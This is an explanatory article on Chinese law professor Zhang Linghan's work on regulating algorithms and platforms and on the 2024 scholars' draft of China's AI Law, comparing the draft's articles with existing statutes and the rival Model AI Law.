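# Zhang Linghan's scholarship on algorithm governance and the 2024 scholars' draft of China's AI Law

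## Who is Zhang Linghan, and what is a scholars' draft law in China?

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) is a Chinese law professor who works on the regulation of algorithms, online platforms and artificial intelligence. She teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing, and in March 2024 she led a group of seven experts who published a proposed text for a national AI law. China had no such law at the time, only narrower rules on particular uses of AI, most of them issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. A government work plan listed a broader law as in preparation. The group's proposal has 96 articles and is written like a statute but has no legal force. Zhang had been writing about algorithms for years before it, so it matters whether an idea comes from her own work or from the group's joint text.

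### Zhang's posts

The China University of Political Science and Law (2022) lists Zhang as a professor and doctoral supervisor at the Institute of Data Law, on a staff page it has since updated. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists the same post, though in one place it calls the institute the "Institute of Data Rule of Law". Zhang (2024) gives the same affiliation in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, an article on what kind of AI law China needs.

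By 2026 Zhang's job title had changed, at least in the press. The byline of *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026), an opinion piece for China Daily Global, lists her as director of the university's Institute for AI Law and Governance. Two months earlier, China Daily had called her dean of the university's School of Artificial Intelligence and Law. These could be two posts or two English names for the same one, and neither title appears on the staff page.

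Zhang came to algorithms from private law. She has written one book on tort liability for online virtual property and another, *Governing Power*, on the regulation of algorithms, and she still sits on the council of a family law society. According to the university, she also serves on an expert committee on communications technology at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and a cybersecurity law committee at the Ministry of Public Security. She joined the UN's advisory body on AI in 2023.

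In September 2024, TIME named Zhang one of the 100 most influential people in AI. Its entry, *Zhang Linghan* (2024), attributes much of China's progress in regulating AI to her influence. The evidence for this large claim is her committee seats, her part in legislative consultations and her position as the draft's first-listed author. Ministries evidently wanted her advice, but none of this identifies a clause that she wrote. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) makes a more modest and probably more accurate claim. In it, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, names Zhang as one of four particularly notable scholars in the country's debates on AI governance.

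### Laws, regulations and departmental rules

Chinese law has several levels, though English writers tend to call every Chinese rule on AI a "regulation". The differences between these levels explain why people wanted an AI law when AI rules already existed.

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, roughly the cabinet, issues administrative regulations. Below it, ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which must not contradict laws or administrative regulations. For example, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023), the State Council planned to send the AI law to the Standing Committee and to consider regulations on network data security and the protection of minors online.

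China's main binding rules on AI up to 2023 were all issued at the departmental level. Sheehan noted that the State Council and the legislature had not been involved in making them, though both would be gatekeepers for a national law. Three of these rules matter here.

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), they let users turn recommendations off, delete the tags used to personalize them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. Platforms must keep lists of trending topics in line with official values, avoid "unreasonable" price discrimination, and protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

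China issued its rules on "deep synthesis" in November 2022, and they took effect in January 2023. The term covers AI that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Providers must review users' requests and the AI's output, put a digital watermark on synthetic content, and add a conspicuous label where it might mislead the public.

The interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC's draft that April would have required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no chatbot developer could have guaranteed to meet. The final text is much less strict. Zhang says it mainly regulates services and the security of their content, and leaves room for work on the underlying models.

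### Algorithm filing

All three sets of rules rely on algorithm filing, also called the algorithm registry. The Chinese government has long used filing (备案) to keep records. Builders file construction projects, for example, and owners of noncommercial websites file their sites. In principle, a filing is not a licence.

Providers must file algorithms that have "public opinion properties" or could mobilize people. According to Sheehan, they must do so within ten business days of starting operation and give the algorithm's name and type, the form of the service, where they use it, and a security self-assessment report. The CAC published the first batch of filings in August 2022, with brief non-technical descriptions. It also collects much that it doesn't publish, including a list of training datasets and whether the input contains biometric data. Companies file for each algorithm rather than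 each product, so some have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

Generative AI changed how this system worked, even though the wording of the rules stayed the same. The 2023 measures only required providers to meet their existing filing duties, but in practice regulators began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe. A draft technical standard of October 2023 defined safety as less than 4 percent objectionable content in each training dataset and acceptable answers to over 90 percent of prompts on sensitive subjects. A filing that the regulator can refuse to accept is hard to tell from a licence, so anyone drafting an AI law had to choose between filing and licensing.

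### How scholars get into the process

The CAC knows a lot about controlling online content but less about machine learning and the legal details of regulating it, so it asks outsiders for advice, sometimes more than a hundred for one set of rules. Sheehan describes informal exchanges, workshops and commissioned reports. Some advisers only comment, while others draft passages, and the regulator occasionally sets up a formal "expert drafting small group" (专家起草小组). Whom it consults depends partly on which CAC bureau leads the work and whom that bureau's head already knows.

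The bureau's text then goes to the rest of the CAC and to other ministries before a draft is released for public comment. The ministries review it again after the comment period, and some sign the final version alongside the CAC. Ministries can add provisions during this process. For example, a ban on using recommendation algorithms for monopolistic practices was missing from the draft but appeared in the final text, very likely because the competition regulator had become a co-signatory.

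Academic work can also influence regulation indirectly. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of how delivery apps pushed riders into running red lights, drawing on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists. The article caused an outcry, and advisers who had helped draft the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms told Sheehan that it prompted the provision on workers.

The origin of the registry is less clear, which is more typical. Liu Deliang, a legal academic, publicly called for one in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Years later, during the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Sheehan offers both as possible origins and doesn't choose between them. The CAC does not always publish the names of its advisers,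 and some of what is known comes from scholars who advertise their own role. According to CUPL's page on Zhang, she has advised on legislation about algorithms, data and platforms "for years", but the page doesn't specify which provisions.

### The 2023 plan and the drafts that followed

Publishing a complete draft law before anyone in government has written one is different from advising a regulator on its text. The occasion for the scholars' draft was the legislative work plan that the State Council (2023) released on 6 June 2023.

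The State Council's official list of projects in the plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), puts the AI law in a long list of bills under preparation for submission, between a law on radio and television and a law on pharmacists. It isn't among the 17 bills due to go to the Standing Committee, each of which has a named ministry or agency to draft it. Feng (2023), in the South China Morning Post report *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, overstated the bill's status by taking the plan to include the submission of a draft. The bill was still on the preparatory list in the 2024 plan, as Geopolitechs (2024) reported.

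The government had said that it wanted an AI law but had not released a text, so academics had a chance to weigh in while the basic questions (what the law should cover, who should enforce it, how strict it should be) were still open. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) describes two groups of policy-minded academics who responded with competing drafts. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released its Model AI Law in August 2023, and Zhang's group followed seven months later.

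Two or three scholars' drafts usually come before an important law in China, according to the state-run Global Times. They don't always have much influence. Webster and Zhou give an example in *Forum*, a collection of comments on the Model AI Law from Stanford's DigiChina project. A government office asked a team from the same academy to work on a privacy law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021. Other scholars' drafts do clearly influence the official bill. Nobody can tell in advance whether a new draft will, and AI moves faster than data protection did.

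"Competing" may also be too strong a word for the two AI drafts. Later in 2024 a journal at Beihang University ran a symposium in *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Six of the seven members of Zhang's group wrote for it alongside Zhou Hui, who led the Model AI Law. The editor wrote in the introduction that faster legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but that the goals, structure and detailed rules of a law were still in serious dispute.

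### The draft of March 2024

Zhang's group presented its text in Beijing on Saturday 16 March 2024, a few days after the European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act. The full Chinese title, in the English translation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, ends with the words "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". It came out on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, on the account of a digital law institute at East China University of Political Science and Law, where one of the drafters works. The seven names appear in this order:

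| Drafter | Position | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Linghan | Professor | China University of Political Science and Law |
| Yang Jianjun | Professor | Northwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Cheng Ying | Senior engineer | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Zhao Jingwu | Associate professor | Beihang University |
| Han Xuzhi | Associate professor | East China University of Political Science and Law |
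| Zheng Zhifeng | Professor | Southwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Xu Xiaoben | Associate professor | Zhongnan University of Economics and Law |

CUPL calls Zhang the lead drafter. Her name comes first on the published list, but no one is listed with a separate role, and the list doesn't show who wrote which articles.

The scholars' draft is not a government bill. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists it as proposed, not enacted, in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). English accounts can easily mislead. The translators' introduction to Zhang and colleagues calls the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", and TIME wrote as though China itself had circulated it. Neither mentions that the State Council was still preparing its own, separate bill.

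Although the draft was unofficial, its drafters had ties to the state. Six of them work at universities, but Cheng Ying's academy is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has worked closely with the CAC on AI rules. All seven had taken part in legislative work before, according to the Global Times. MLex, a trade news service, reported in *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024) that government had prompted the proposal. If so, the draft would be closer to the 2005 privacy draft, which an official body requested. But this is a single report, and the four drafters the Global Times interviewed at the launch, including Zhang, did not mention a commission. Zhang told the paper that she believed the draft provided directions for China's future AI legislation.

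## What does Zhang argue about algorithms and platforms?

Zhang published her main papers on algorithms between about 2018 and 2023, before the scholars' draft. The earliest is about a person who wants to know the reason for an automated decision they received. Within about three years, she was writing about the company that runs the software and what a regulator could require of it before anyone complained.

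### From explanations to algorithmic power

*商业自动化决策的算法解释权研究* (2018) is Zhang's study of the right to an explanation of automated decisions in business. A lender's software, for example, may turn down an applicant without giving reasons. It is then hard for the applicant to tell whether the refusal came from a mistake in the data or an ordinary commercial judgement, and harder still to contest it. A right to an explanation lets the applicant demand the reasons from the lender.

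Other Chinese lawyers were working on the same problem. In *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, Sun and Xiao (2024) name Zhang and Zheng Ge as scholars who stressed that intelligent algorithms called for new protections of rights. Sun and Xiao date legal academics' interest in algorithmic power to 2018 and count more than 50 Chinese articles on it since then. In *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, an article on automated investment advice, Xu Feng (2019) listed the right to an explanation as one of several alternatives to publishing an algorithm. Xu expected secrecy to remain the norm and thought that people who asked for transparency really wanted a short account of an algorithm's logic, assumptions, limits and risks.

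*算法权力的兴起、异化及法律规制* (The Rise, Distortion and Legal Regulation of Algorithmic Power, 2019) examines the capacity of those who run automated systems to steer or decide matters for other people. Zhang calls this capacity algorithmic power. The word "power" matters to lawyers because law has long been used to limit power, mostly the state's. Hao Zhibin's 2023 study of government by algorithm, *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, quotes Zhang's paper on how the algorithmic power of public bodies intertwines with that of private companies.

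A pandemic case that Hao mentions separately shows what this can look like. A mobile operator recorded the wrong location for a user, and the user's health code, which local authorities relied on to control movement, turned red. The code stayed red even after the location was corrected, and the user ended up in quarantine. It isn't obvious whether that person should complain to the company or the government.

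In a 2020 paper, Zhang examined the conflict between automated government decisions and due process. Chinese administrative law gives people facing a penalty procedural rights, such as hearing the reasons and responding to them. Software that issues a penalty instantly can leave no time for either.

### Why rights and content rules fall short

In the 2021 paper *网络平台监管的算法问责制构建*, Zhang argues for building algorithm accountability into the supervision of platforms. Platforms would have to answer for how they design and use their algorithms, not only for individual pieces of unlawful content. Zhang bases this argument on the limits of two older tools, individual rights and liability for content.

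People have to use their rights to benefit from them, but many don't know there is anything to ask about. Hao cites a survey of 6,941 people in which 56 percent had little or no idea how companies applied algorithms, and 65 percent had little or no idea what companies used them for. Even someone who does ask may struggle to get an explanation. Article 24(3) of China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law includes a right to request one, but in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, Liu and Zhao (2024), two writers from a Shanghai court, find the provision vague. They suggest that judges examine whether the decision had a "major impact", whether the content of the explanation is lawful and reasonable, and how much detail the situation calls for. The need for such a list three years later suggests that the right is not yet easy to enforce.

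Even with better drafting, an explanation would also be limited because it concerns one decision about one person, while the system keeps making the same kind of decision about everyone else.

Another weakness of liability for content is that it assumes the harm is in a specific item. In Sheehan's account, the Communist Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a news story until Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, handed that choice to an algorithm. ByteDance's founder said in 2016 that the app was a neutral platform and didn't need an editor-in-chief. Regulators responded in 2019 with rules that sorted content into encouraged, discouraged and illegal. Those categories can cover a vulgar video but are of little use against a feed of lawful articles that narrows what someone reads.

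Chinese law had already begun to regulate more than content by then. According to *Algorithm Liability in Electronic Commerce Law and Its Improvement*, the E-Commerce Law required platforms to offer search results not customized for the user, and the core task of algorithm liability should be to balance power between platforms and customers. This is close to the idea behind accountability, although the duty covers only one kind of algorithm.

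The accountability approach adds duties before and after a system's launch. Before launch, a platform assesses an algorithm's risks and files information about it with the regulator. After launch, audits check what the system actually does. If it causes harm, the authorities look for fault in the design, so a company can't escape responsibility by saying that the machine made the decision. The earlier assessment and filing help the authorities find fault because they leave a record of what the company knew and when.

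Some of this is contentious. Shen Weiwei, a colleague of Zhang's at CUPL, argues in *算法透明原则的迷思* that transparency rules imposed in advance are usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that holding companies to account afterwards works better. Shen mainly objects to a general duty of transparency, which a confidential filing with a regulator doesn't impose. But a filing is useful only if the regulator understands it. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report of a meeting at which CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors. Hao writes that the procedures for filing, assessment and algorithm liability still needed clarifying in 2023, after the first rules had taken effect.

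### A delivery app's dispatch algorithm

Food delivery shows what the extra duties could do. By 2020, Meituan and Ele.me had 98 percent of the Chinese market between them. Their software assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and calculated a rider's pay for each trip. The companies were competing fiercely and often tuned the software to minimize both delivery times and pay. Riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to keep up.

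Content liability does not help here because nobody has posted anything. A rider with a right to an explanation could ask why an order allowed only 28 minutes, for example, and the company might truthfully answer that the system had learned the figure from earlier trips, when riders may also have been speeding. The rider would then understand the deadline but still face a similar one on the next order.

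Accountability would begin before the company switched the system on. The company would first assess whether a rider could meet the predicted times without breaking traffic law, and how lateness affected pay. It would then file a description of the system and the risks it had found with the regulator. After launch, an auditor could compare the deadlines with real journeys and accident records. If a rider then died after jumping a light at a junction, a court or regulator could consider not only the rider's decision but also whether the company knew that its deadlines were unsafe, or had never tested them.

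Chinese regulators eventually acted on the design of delivery algorithms. In July 2021, seven agencies told delivery platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set workloads and delivery times and to adopt a "moderate" one. The CAC's later rules on recommendation algorithms included an article on workers. Meituan later said in a public filing that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority.

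So this kind of rule can change what a company does, but it is much less certain that it helped the riders. The account in the filing is Meituan's own, and Sheehan found anecdotal evidence that the work was still grueling. An outside audit would be a better test. Guidelines issued in April 2026 are a step in that direction. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026), they require regular audits, and platforms must consult trade unions and workers' representatives on pay and estimated task times. Neither an individual right to an explanation nor a filing provides that consultation.

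### Is algorithmic power the right concept?

Critics have mostly challenged the idea of algorithmic power rather than the list of duties. Hao writes that scholars who build regulation around algorithmic power have not produced a logically rigorous approach, partly because they disagree about what algorithmic power is. Some say that algorithms are themselves a form of power. Others equate algorithmic power with the power of platforms, and a third group denies that algorithms are power at all, because any coercion comes from people. Hao also asks whether, if algorithms were power, the law would regulate the algorithm, the power, or some compound of the two.

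Government holds public power, platforms hold private power, and individuals hold rights. Hao proposes that the law instead regulate the relationship between each pair. This allows for a possibility that the usual approach neglects, which is that platforms, with their better data, could act as a check on government. But a platform that depends on the government's goodwill seems unlikely to do so.

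Hao criticizes a whole body of writing rather than Zhang in particular, and cites her 2019 paper in support, because the mixing of public and private power is the reason for wanting a new framework. Lawmakers can require a delivery company to audit its dispatch system without settling the dispute over whether algorithms are power. It is harder for them to decide how far the same duties should bind a ministry without a definition.

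Sun and Xiao think the concept is too narrow. They point out that an engineer can make a surveillance algorithm accurate but can't decide which street corner the police should watch. They prefer the term "digital power", which covers the choice to use a technology as well as the workings of its algorithm. For the same reason, they only partly accept Chen Jinghui's 2020 proposal that the law should treat algorithms as a matter of due process and stop trying to open the black box. They think fair procedure doesn't settle whether the rules that officials build into a system are legitimate. Zhou and Huang (2026) go further in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性*, arguing that a division into public and private cannot explain digital power, which belongs to a third domain of its own. If they are right, it isn't enough to describe public and private power as intertwined.

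Zheng Yushuang (2025), another CUPL professor, tries to repair the concept in *人工智能算法的法律规制*. Zheng would treat algorithms as institutions, much as lawyers treat a court or a market as an arrangement with its own rules. Regulation would then focus more on building that institution well than on reaching a particular goal. It would bring algorithmic power into a reliable framework while leaving room for algorithms to generate their own social norms. Zheng expects this to settle the legal status of algorithmic power and stop it from expanding unnoticed. The framework is compatible with Zhang's proposals and could easily include filing or auditing. Leaving room for algorithms to generate norms departs from those proposals, because it treats algorithms as a source of rules as well as something for rules to restrain.

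### Synthetic media, generative AI and the courts

Dispatch algorithms make decisions about people, while deep synthesis systems produce pictures or voices and often have a longer chain of companies behind them. China's 2022 rules on deep synthesis therefore place duties on firms that provide "technical support" as well as on the service that the public uses. Both must assess security and file with the registry, which added a separate process for the supporting firms.

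Zhang developed this kind of distinction for generative AI in *生成式人工智能的法律定位与分层治理* (2023), which proposes governing models and services in separate layers. Different companies can build a homework helper, a customer-service bot and a tool for writing advertisements on the same model. The model's developer can't know everything those companies will do with it, and they may be unable to inspect its training data. Duties about training therefore fit the developer better, and duties towards users fit the company that deals with them. A single rule that put every duty on the service provider would make it responsible for things it cannot check.

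The layers also partly address the argument of Sun and Xiao, who cite ChatGPT as evidence that algorithms are only part of digital technology. Such systems also depend on computing power and human feedback, so a law that covers only "the algorithm" may miss much of what shapes their behaviour. Regulating the model reduces this problem but creates a new one, which is where to draw the line when one company trains a model and another retrains it for a special purpose.

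By 2024 Zhang was applying similar ideas to litigation. Chen Zengbao and Zhang Linghan (2024) wrote *算法技术的法律规制* for a joint research group of the Hangzhou Internet Court and CUPL, funded by a Supreme People's Court research programme. They want judges and regulators to weigh the industry's growth against the public interest, legal order and digital rights. To do this, they call for specialized knowledge, attention to the particular use, and more coherent rules. Their keywords include "full chain" governance, which suggests an interest in the whole life of an algorithm as well as the moment of harm.

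This paper is more cautious than the title of the 2019 paper would suggest. It includes industry development among the interests to balance, and its abstract does not use the language of power. Zhang may have changed emphasis, but she wrote the paper jointly with a court, so it is weak evidence of her own views.

### Did Zhang shape the rules of 2021 and 2022?

The CAC's rules contain several ideas that Zhang wrote about, including filing, self-assessment and a right to an explanation. Others were already discussing most of these ideas, so the overlap does not show that she was the source.

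Filing is the clearest case. Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, arguing that nobody outside Baidu could tell whether the company had tampered with its search results for money. Xu's 2019 article also listed filing, two years before Zhang's paper on accountability. The CAC had set up its own registration system for blockchains in 2019, so its officials had little need for a professor to suggest registration.

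New York City's directory, the other possible origin that Sheehan gives, covers only public agencies' tools, such as a model that assesses teachers by comparing pupils' results with predictions. China's registry covers companies, not government. That difference counts a little against Zhang's influence as well, since her 2019 paper dealt with algorithmic power in both the public and private sectors.

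Sheehan thinks that companies' self-assessment reports probably follow an earlier CAC document, from 2018, on security assessments for internet services that could sway public opinion. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which drafted a pledge and technical requirements for recommendation algorithms. The term "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic media, entered policy debate through a 2020 report from Tencent's research institute, which wanted a less sinister-sounding term than "deepfake".

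Zhang wrote about the right to an explanation three years before it entered Chinese law, so her claim to have been early is stronger there than on accountability. The Party's Central Committee had already called for legislation on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in December 2020, and the CAC published its draft recommendation rules in August 2021. Zhang's accountability paper also appeared in 2021, so any resemblance between it and the rules could equally come from discussions that she and the drafters both took part in.

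Zhang may well have been involved in drafting the rules. Her university, TIME and the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, all report that she advised on legislation in this field. TIME credits progress in the field, including the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, largely to her influence, but neither its profile nor the think tank's names a provision she worked on. Sheehan's 2024 history of the two sets of rules credits Liu by name and never mentions Zhang, which would be surprising if she had been the main author of the filing system. She could still have had a smaller role, because Sheehan leaves most of the advisers anonymous.

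Her committee work is one way Zhang could have influenced the final recommendation rules. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, note that the rules involved other authorities besides the CAC, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Ministry of Public Security also signed them. Zhang sits on an expert committee at each of these ministries, but that doesn't show that either committee worked on the rules, or that she had joined it by then.

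## How far do Zhang's ideas appear in the 2024 scholars' draft?

Zhang's role in the scholars' draft is easier to study than her role in the CAC's rules, because nobody outside the CAC can say how much she contributed to those. Her name is on the draft, and in spring 2024 she also published two pieces about what an AI law should do. Several of her co-drafters wrote essays too, so readers can compare what each chose to defend.

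Many of Zhang's ideas appear in the draft. But much of the text follows existing Chinese statutes, sometimes almost word for word, and a co-drafter argued for one of the draft's boldest provisions, which lets developers train models on copyrighted work without paying.

### What Zhang wanted from an AI law

In her *Law Science* article, Zhang treats AI as a field in which countries compete over rules as well as technology. She wants the law to promote development, put people at the centre of its design and draw on China's earlier internet legislation. Because AI's development is so uncertain, she favours a general-provisions statute, which would set out common principles and institutions and have details added in stages. Chinese lawyers know this form from the Civil Code, as the legislature passed its general part in 2017 and the rest in 2020.

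Zhang's essay in the Beihang symposium applies these ideas to the draft. It quotes the line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, citing a People's Daily report on Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business representatives in June 2023. She evidently agrees with the line, but it is official language, not her own theory. She describes China as a "leading chaser" in AI and concludes that the law should lighten providers' duties, tolerate some mistakes and sometimes excuse liability.

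This is quite a change of emphasis from her papers on algorithmic power, where she argued that platforms were held responsible for too little. Some of that concern remains in the human-centred half of her argument. She writes that innovation should not come at the expense of individual rights, and points to the draft's chapter on those rights and to its first principle, which is about ethics.

Like Zhang, some other drafters wanted a law that would promote development. In *论人工智能法的多维规制体系* (2024), Zhao Jingwu called for an "AI Technology Promotion Law" instead of a law focused on safety. Cheng Ying, the engineer from the industry ministry's think tank, wanted subsidies and tax breaks to fill gaps in China's supply chain. Yang Jianjun put more weight on safety and wanted the law to prevent the use of AI to detect people's emotions at work or in school, but the draft has no such rule. The draft's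 longest chapter, with 18 of the 96 articles, covers development.

The draft only partly follows the general-provisions style. Under Article 61, regulators set the standards for grading AI, and under Article 43 they set the procedure for reporting major incidents. Other articles set exact deadlines and fines, and one chapter covers nine special uses, from courts to self-driving cars. Cheng thought the law would be "better coarse than fine" and would have left road testing and medical liability to separate legislation. Zheng Zhifeng defended the chapter, arguing that it could deal with the typical problems in general terms and guide later laws.

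### Comparing the articles

The journal received the symposium essays on 8 May 2024, almost two months after the draft came out, so they are good evidence of what each drafter supported but weaker evidence of who wrote which part of the draft. The table compares Zhang's essay with the draft's main provisions and the closest existing law.

| Articles | Content | Link to Zhang | Closest existing law |
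|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 35 | Information about a service; explanation, refusal and human review of decisions | She defends the rights to know and to refuse; explanation is only a resemblance to her earlier work | Personal Information Protection Law |
| 42 | Risk assessment before launch | Resemblance to her work on accountability | Personal Information Protection Law |
| 50–57 | Extra duties for critical AI | Stated | Cybersecurity Law |
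| 61 | Grading and categorization | Stated | Data Security Law |
| 87 | Safe harbour for service providers | None stated; Cheng argues for it | Civil Code |
| 90 | Liability for foundation models | Stated, and close to her 2023 paper | No close match |
| 93 | Lighter penalties for compliant firms | Stated | Leniency rules in the Criminal Procedure Law |
| 95 | Exclusions from the law | Stated for research and free open-source AI | Personal Information Protection Law, for household use |

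The core of Article 35 in the scholars' draft more likely comes from existing law than from Zhang's work. The Personal Information Protection Law already contained a right to an explanation and a right to refuse a decision made only by automated means. Article 35 extends both rights to organizations and adds a right to have the decision made again with a human involved. Zhang had written about the right to an explanation since 2018, but her essay lists only rights to equality, knowledge, privacy and refusal.

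Before launch, Article 42 requires a company to assess bias, effects on people's rights, and whether its safeguards suit the risk. This looks like algorithm accountability in practice, but the test for safeguards and the duty to keep the report for three years come almost word for word from the privacy law's article on impact assessments. The main additions are the ethics review and the checks for bias.

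Zhang defends the critical AI category and grading at length. Critical AI covers systems used in critical information infrastructure, systems with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size. Here too the drafters reused older law. The Cybersecurity Law already required operators of critical infrastructure to set up a security department and assess their risks every year. The Data Security Law grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm misuse could do, and Article 61 applies the same two tests to AI. This borrowing is consistent with Zhang's recommendation to learn from earlier internet legislation, but Yang recommended much the same, and most Chinese lawyers probably would have too.

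The safe harbour is much more plausibly Cheng's idea than Zhang's. Under Article 87, if a user infringes someone's rights through an AI service, the injured person can notify the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider must pass on the notice and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If it delays, it shares liability for the additional damage. The Civil Code has a similar procedure for online platforms. Cheng called for one for AI, but Zhang's essay doesn't mention the idea.

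Cheng also argued for the fair use of training data, because research had found that Chinese companies trained their large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets, while work on good Chinese datasets lagged. A note to the essay sets out nearly the same conditions as Article 24: the use must differ from the work's original purpose, not affect the work's normal use and not unreasonably harm the owner.

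Han Xuzhi made the most detailed case for the law's scope, which Han wanted to cover the whole chain from development to use, with exceptions for pure research, free open-source AI, personal or household use, and the military. The drafters included all four exceptions. Han cited Article 72 of the privacy law as the precedent for the household exception and warned that without the research exception, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments. Zhao explained the provisions on AI insurance and digital literacy to the Global Times at the launch.

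The strongest evidence for Zhang's influence is in the draft's treatment of foundation models, which no earlier Chinese statute had covered. Article 90 puts liability first on whoever builds on a model or uses the result, and only in some cases on the model's provider. Zhang defends the article in her essay, and it resembles her 2023 proposal to govern models and services in separate layers. But Cheng also wanted a clear division of responsibility, along with an exemption for open-source models.

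### A medical triage service

To see how these provisions would work together, suppose a company sells hospitals a service that ranks patients by how urgently they need care. The service runs on a closed foundation model that the company licenses from another firm.

A ranking like this can affect a patient's life, so the service would very likely count as critical AI. Regulators identify critical systems and notify the provider. The company then has seven working days to register on a national platform, and the regulator has 30 working days to complete the filing or ask for more material. The company must already have assessed the risks before launch, and must now assess them at least once a year and report to the regulator. Under Article 72, the hospital's staff may use the ranking only as a reference.

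Suppose the service ranks a man with chest pain as a low priority, a nurse leaves him in the queue, and he dies. If this were an ordinary AI service, his family would have to show that the provider had failed in its duties. For critical AI, Article 85 presumes the provider is at fault, so the triage company is liable unless it can prove otherwise. Its yearly assessments would be important evidence, and could hurt its case if they showed that the system often missed heart attacks. The hospital is also liable if it was at fault, for instance by telling nurses to follow the ranking without checking it.

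The foundation model's provider faces less risk of liability. Under Article 90, it shares liability only if it knew, or should have known, that the triage company was using the model for something illegal, and did nothing. A mistaken ranking isn't in itself an illegal activity. The family could still argue that the provider had breached its own duties, such as those on the quality of training data. If the model is large enough to be critical AI, they could try to use the presumption of fault against the provider as well, but the drafters didn't explain how Articles 85 and 90 apply together.

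Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the presumption as falling on developers in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, but Article 85 names only the provider. If one company trains a model and another supplies it, this difference could determine what each company has to prove.

If the model were open-source and free to download instead of closed, its publisher would have no duties under the law, because Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI. This exclusion would apparently apply even if the model were large enough to be critical. If the publisher charged for the model, the exclusion would not apply, but Article 90 would still exempt the publisher from sharing liability for what others did with the model.

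The triage company gains almost nothing from the change. Its service is neither free nor open-source, so it must still register, assess the risks every year and face the presumption of fault. It may be able to examine an open model more closely than a closed one. But if the error came from badly chosen training data, the people who chose the data would have no duty under this law. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's argument for separate layers, which would give the model's developer duties about training.

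A hospital could go further and publish its own triage software free, with open code, then argue that the law didn't apply to it altogether, although the danger to patients would be the same. Han justifies the exception on the grounds that publishers of open-source models have little control over what others do with them. That is a good reason not to blame publishers for other people's conduct, but it doesn't justify excusing them from checking their own work.

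### The size of the fine

If the triage company refused to register, regulators could confiscate its illegal income and fine it up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, Article 82 allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. For a company with 2 billion yuan in turnover, 5 percent is 100 million yuan (about $14 million), twice the fixed 50 million.

The drafters didn't specify which limit applies. The uncertainty matters even more for a small firm. If its annual turnover is 200 million yuan, the maximum fine could be 10 million yuan (5 percent of turnover) or 50 million yuan (25 percent). Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law has the same two limits and also doesn't specify which applies.

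Under Article 93, a company with a working compliance system could receive a reduced penalty, or none. Zhang's essay describes this as an exemption from administrative and criminal liability on the basis of compliance, which makes it sound more generous than it is. The company must also cooperate, correct the problem and accept its penalty, and in criminal cases it must admit guilt. Even then, the authorities "may" reduce or waive the penalty but don't have to.

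### The Model AI Law's negative list

The rival Model AI Law would treat the triage service differently. Its main tool is a negative list of activities. Zhou Hui, who led the project, explains in the symposium that a company would need a licence before developing or providing anything on the list. The provider of an unlisted service would have to file only once the service reached a certain number of users. Research and development outside the list would need no filing.

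Zhou also wants a single national AI authority, so that several agencies don't regulate the same thing. The scholars' draft keeps the existing departments, each responsible for its own field, and adds a mechanism to coordinate them. The triage company might therefore have to satisfy both health and internet regulators.

Zhou objects to grading, arguing that AI changes quickly and that unclear grades would unsettle companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. Zhang answers that regulators can adjust the grades as the technology and its uses change, and so avoid imposing one rule on everyone. This is a reasonable defence of grading, but it doesn't really meet Zhou's point, because knowing that a grade may change next year won't reassure a company that is worried about its grade today.

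The negative list doesn't remove the problem, though. When the first version came out in 2023, Webster and Zhou noted that its drafters hadn't specified how regulators would compile the list. Lin Huanmin (*论人工智能立法的基本路径*, 2024) argues more generally that risk-based regulation is difficult because the risks are hard to assess and classify, an objection that applies to both proposals.

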